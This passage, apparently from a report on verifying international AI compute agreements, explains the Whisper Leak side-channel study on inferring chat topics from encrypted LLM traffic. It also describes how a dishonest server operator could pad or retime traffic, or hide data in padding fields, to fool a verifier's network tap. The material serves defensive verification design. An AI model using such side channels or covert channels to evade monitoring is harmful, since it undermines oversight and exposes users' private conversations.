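TLS hides the content of a message, but anyone on the network path can see its length and when each packet passes. In the 2025 Whisper Leak study, Microsoft researchers trained software to distinguish questions about money laundering from ordinary questions put to language models, using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the reply. Across 28 models, the software often scored above 98 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy. For many models, it could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without any false alarms in a simulated stream with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering.

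The result is mainly a warning about customers' privacy. A verifier's tap that reported the size and time of every packet would reveal much of what encryption is supposed to hide, so it should report only hashes and totals. The warden's fixed release schedule removes the original timing, and equal-sized packets would hide the original sizes. After the study, some AI companies instead began adding random text of varying length to each packet. That protects ordinary customers, but under an agreement it would give a dishonest prover another field that it could fill with data of its choice.

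Packet sizes and timing are much weaker evidence against the prover than one would expect from the Whisper Leak figures. Whisper Leak trained its software on traffic from servers whose operators were not trying to disguise it. A prover who controls the server can pad forbidden traffic or change its timing so that it looks like any other traffic.

Traffic totals are harder to fake. A megabyte of ciphertext cannot carry more than a megabyte of information, so the tap's count puts an upper limit on what a service could have exported, even if the verifier has not decrypted its traffic. The verifier can also compare the count with the operator's declarations. If the example site declares 492 trillion tokens for June, with every token in its own packet, the tap should have counted about that many outgoing data packets. A much lower count would mean that the GPUs spent part of the month on something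 other than the declared answers. If the count matches, the prover may still have sent false packets to reach that number, and the verifier would have to decrypt some of the packets to find out.
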